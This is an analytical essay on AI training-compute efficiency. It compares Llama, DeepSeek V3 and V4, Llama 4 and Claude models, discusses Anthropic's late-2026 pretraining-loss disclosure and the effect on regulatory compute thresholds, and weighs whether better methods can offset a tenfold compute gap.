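### Llama 3.1 405B as a starting point

A catch-up estimate depends on its starting points. If the first model to reach some level wasted compute, the next few will appear to make extraordinary progress. A critic of the 60-fold estimate raised this objection, arguing that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, both widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods.

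When the analyst recalculated the rate without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim had been wrong. Llama had led at only one of the capability levels, but the fitted rate there was 210-fold a year, one of the highest in the data. A small model released a year later also strongly influenced that rate.

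The method had other weaknesses. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two or three models. Most closed models were missing because their compute is secret, and if one had reached Llama's level first with less compute, Llama should not have been the starting point. Newer models may also have seen more benchmark questions in training, or may reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The author forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The critic still thought the method overstated progress but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

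Llama can be inefficient without having distorted that particular estimate. The evidence that it was inefficient comes from models of the same period, including Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.6 points below the 405-billion-parameter model on Epoch AI's index. Llama 3.3 70B, released five months later with the same number of parameters and no more training compute, scored only 1.5 points below it. Meta had closed more than half of the gap (own calculation), mostly through better post-training. The confidence intervals are too wide for the exact share to be reliable.

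Claude 3.5 Sonnet is further evidence that Llama was not the state of the art in efficiency in mid-2024. It did better than Llama on most tests and, judging by Amodei's remark about its cost, was probably cheaper to train. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's accounting is unknown.

Llama was less wasteful as a store of knowledge, since the smaller dense models did not match its recall of facts.

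### On trend, behind it or ahead of it

Amodei made the best-known case that V3 was nothing out of the ordinary. In 2020, a team he led had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. By January 2025 he guessed that the rate was about 4. His argument then ran as follows:

1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model of equal quality should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
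2. V3 was worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o. Amodei put the difference at a factor of about 2 in compute and thought this generous to DeepSeek.
3. A model of V3's quality should therefore cost about 8 times less than the American models of a year before.
4. Sonnet had not cost 8 times as much as V3, so V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The last step holds if Sonnet cost less than about 45 million dollars (own calculation), and "a few" tens of millions suggests that it did. As a check on the trend, Amodei noted that Sonnet's price was about a tenth of GPT-4's, 15 months after GPT-4's release. That is a price drop of 6.3 times a year (own calculation), although price also depends on the seller's margin.

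The second step is the weakest. Without the factor of 2, the trend predicts a 3- to 4-fold saving, and V3's roughly 4- to 7-fold saving over Sonnet would put it slightly ahead of the trend. The evidence for the factor is mixed. V3 is only 1.3 points behind the October version of Sonnet on Epoch AI's index and far ahead of it in mathematics, but Sonnet is clearly better at repairing real software, a point Amodei stressed. Amodei was also arguing for tighter chip export controls, and a sudden Chinese breakthrough would have complicated that case. He credited DeepSeek with pushing the mixture-of-experts method further than anyone before, but thought the real news was that the first company to show the expected saving was Chinese.

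Epoch AI, which has no stake in Anthropic's reputation, reached a similar conclusion. Its best guess, based on a comparison of V3's base model with those of the leading American laboratories, was that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months in software efficiency. If efficiency improves 3 to 6 times a year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 (own calculation), so a leading laboratory could have trained an equivalent of V3 with about half the compute. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because those laboratories publish neither their compute nor their base models.

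The opposite reading was that frontier ability had become cheap. Willison concluded early on that less than $6 million now bought a frontier model, and the fall in Nvidia's shares suggests that many investors agreed. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that people who held this view had not followed the earlier declines in cost and so mistook a continuing trend for a sudden drop. In his essay he also objected to treating AI as a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper. The price of V3's level of ability had fallen a long way, but the leading companies were already spending money to reach a higher level.

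These positions conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. V3 is far ahead of the trend when measured from Llama but close to it when measured from Sonnet. Sonnet is the better baseline for judging whether progress had accelerated, since it was closer to the best methods of its day, although Llama is better documented.

### Llama 4 and DeepSeek's later models

If Meta's dense design caused much of the difference, Meta's training compute should have dropped when it changed the design. Meta made that change in April 2025 with Llama 4, its first mixture-of-experts family. According to Meta's model card, Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion total parameters, 17 billion of them active, and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens in 2.38 million H100 hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 13 times as many GPU-hours and 17 times as many FLOP (own calculation). Maverick's base model scored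 62.9 on MMLU-Pro in Meta's tests, compared with 61.6 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta's total was thus lower than DeepSeek's 2.79 million GPU hours, but it excludes the training of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters. Maverick learned from Behemoth's outputs during pretraining. If Behemoth processed the same 22 trillion tokens, it used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Llama 3.1 405B (own calculation). Llama 4 also came out more than three months after DeepSeek's technical report, so Meta may have used some of DeepSeek's methods.

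Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model with 109 billion total parameters and the same number of active parameters as Maverick, took 5.0 million GPU-hours because it trained on about 40 trillion tokens. The 6-FLOP rule implies that Meta's chips averaged 262 trillion FLOP/s for Maverick and 227 trillion for Scout, compared with 343 trillion for V3 (own calculation). Meta could adopt the sparse design quickly, but it did not match the speed per chip that DeepSeek had reached with slower links between chips.

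DeepSeek's next generation of models kept most of V3's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models called Pro and Flash, describes the same kind of expert layers, the same multi-token prediction and the same bias method for balancing loads. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many machines a token could be sent to and replaced the dense first layers with expert layers. It also changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates, so that training converged faster. The table compares these models with V3, with compute from the 6-FLOP rule (own calculation).

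| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
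| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |

V4-Flash took a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, but its base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. This gives only a lower limit on the efficiency gain, because the tests do not show how much compute V3's methods would have needed to match V4-Flash. V4-Pro used three times V3's compute, a modest increase for about a year and a half. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by 3 to 6 months, no more than the lag Epoch AI had estimated for V3.

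In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion total parameters, and began to retire V4-Pro in its favour. The new model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so it has no single active parameter count. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, the 6-FLOP rule would put its pretraining compute between 1.6 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, no more than V3's (own calculation, with an assumed token count). DeepSeek says the model beats V4-Pro on benchmarks and credits new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced R1. Reinforcement learning used a negligible share of V3's compute, but a pretraining estimate covers less of the total if a developer moves more compute into that stage.

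Outside tests supported more modest claims. Franzen (2026), writing for VentureBeat, found that early results pointed to better value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek charged 60 cents per million output tokens at off-peak times, a little over half of V3's original full price. Much of the work on the model went into making it cheaper to use. The subtitle of the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), refers to compressing the cache that a model keeps for earlier tokens.

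### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until late 2026, estimates of the compute used by the best closed models came mostly from outsiders. That November, OpenAI released its pretraining losses and proposed using such losses to set common limits on development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's pretraining losses.

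*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

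The disclosure is consistent with an earlier statement by Anthropic, which Willison (2025) recorded in March 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP is only 2.6 times Llama 3.1 405B's compute and 30 times V3's (own calculation). Yet the models below that limit were far more capable than either, partly because post-training had become much more effective, as the following figures from 机器之心's account show. The index is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

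| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

Between June 2024 and February 2025, the period in which V3 was released, Anthropic's Sonnet models became much more capable while their pretraining loss did not change. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a clearly worse loss. DeepSeek's achievement with V3 was in pretraining, whereas its American competitors' released models were then improving mainly through work done after pretraining.

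Losses later began to fall faster. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, reached 0.237, and an internal model from November 2026 reached 0.225. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, but that benchmark results had not sped up to match. The relationship between text prediction and ability evidently changes over time, which is another reason to be cautious about any efficiency estimate converted from a loss.

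The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions to the 10^26 figure. In a discussion of the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov argued that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. By backslashN's account, Anthropic confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not publish a count for each model, so outsiders can't compute an annual rate from its statement, although they can compare V3 with Llama.

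### Forecasts and laws based on compute

Outside estimates usually put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A mid-2026 Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much, so compute grew by no more than about 1.6 times a year. If methods improved 3 to 6 times a year over the same period, the combined gain is equivalent to using roughly 180 to 1,800 times as much compute (own calculation). The range is wide because small differences in the annual rate compound. The comparison also mixes two companies' models. Still, even the low end is far above the fivefold growth in compute, so raw compute is a poor measure of progress.

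Slow growth in training runs does not mean that companies needed less compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a 90-fold increase in the annual rate (own calculation). OpenAI's spending tripled each year. This money pays for experiments and answering users as well as training runs. Amodei had predicted this when V3 came out, arguing that companies put any savings into training smarter models because those are worth more.

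Legal compute thresholds have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so they may not cover leading models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants laws to consider capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as training compute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

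V3 would fall below even the lower threshold. V4-Pro is 3 percent short of it by the 6-FLOP rule, but would probably exceed it if the parts of training that the rule omits were counted. A fixed threshold also weakens over time as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in 15 to 25 months. At the catch-up rate, a factor of 16 a year, it would take 10 months (own calculation).

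Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN considered the disclosure very bad news for these proposals. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods save a factor of 3, a newcomer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are Nesov's guesses, but the objection is still valid because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability without making it small.

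### Whether efficiency can close a tenfold gap

V3 encouraged hopes that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI examined this idea in April 2026. By then, some American companies had at least ten times as much compute as many of their Chinese competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An efficiency gain narrows such a gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than the one with more. DeepSeek published V3's methods, so anyone with more chips could use them too.

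Epoch AI considered three ways in which the poorer companies might benefit more.

Labs with fewer chips could invent better methods. The shortage gives them a reason to take risks, as DeepSeek did with sparse models and FP8, while a company planning a far larger run may prefer a proven design. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Methods that work better at larger scale also give the most benefit to whoever has the largest runs.

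Followers could copy the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, in some cases with several times less compute. But even a follower that learned everything on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept advancing. The leader could also copy its followers.

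Of the three, distillation favors the weaker company most, because that company learns from the stronger one's model, but a several-fold saving would not close a tenfold compute gap. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute at the frontier, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

DeepSeek's small lag seems to contradict this rate of progress. At 3 to 6 times a year, a company with a tenth of the compute should be 15 to 25 months behind (own calculation), but DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is only 3 to 6 months behind. Distillation and copying could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI's data also suggest that the gap in training runs may be smaller than the gap in budgets. V4-Pro used about 10^25 FLOP and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, so the gap for those models is less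 than tenfold, and for many of them much less. The richer companies use most of their extra compute for experiments and serving customers, not for the final training run.

Epoch AI expected the gap in capabilities to stay the same or widen over the next two to three years. American companies were building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and China's weaker chip production held back their Chinese competitors. Companies with more compute can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI considered this effect small in April 2026 but expected it to grow.
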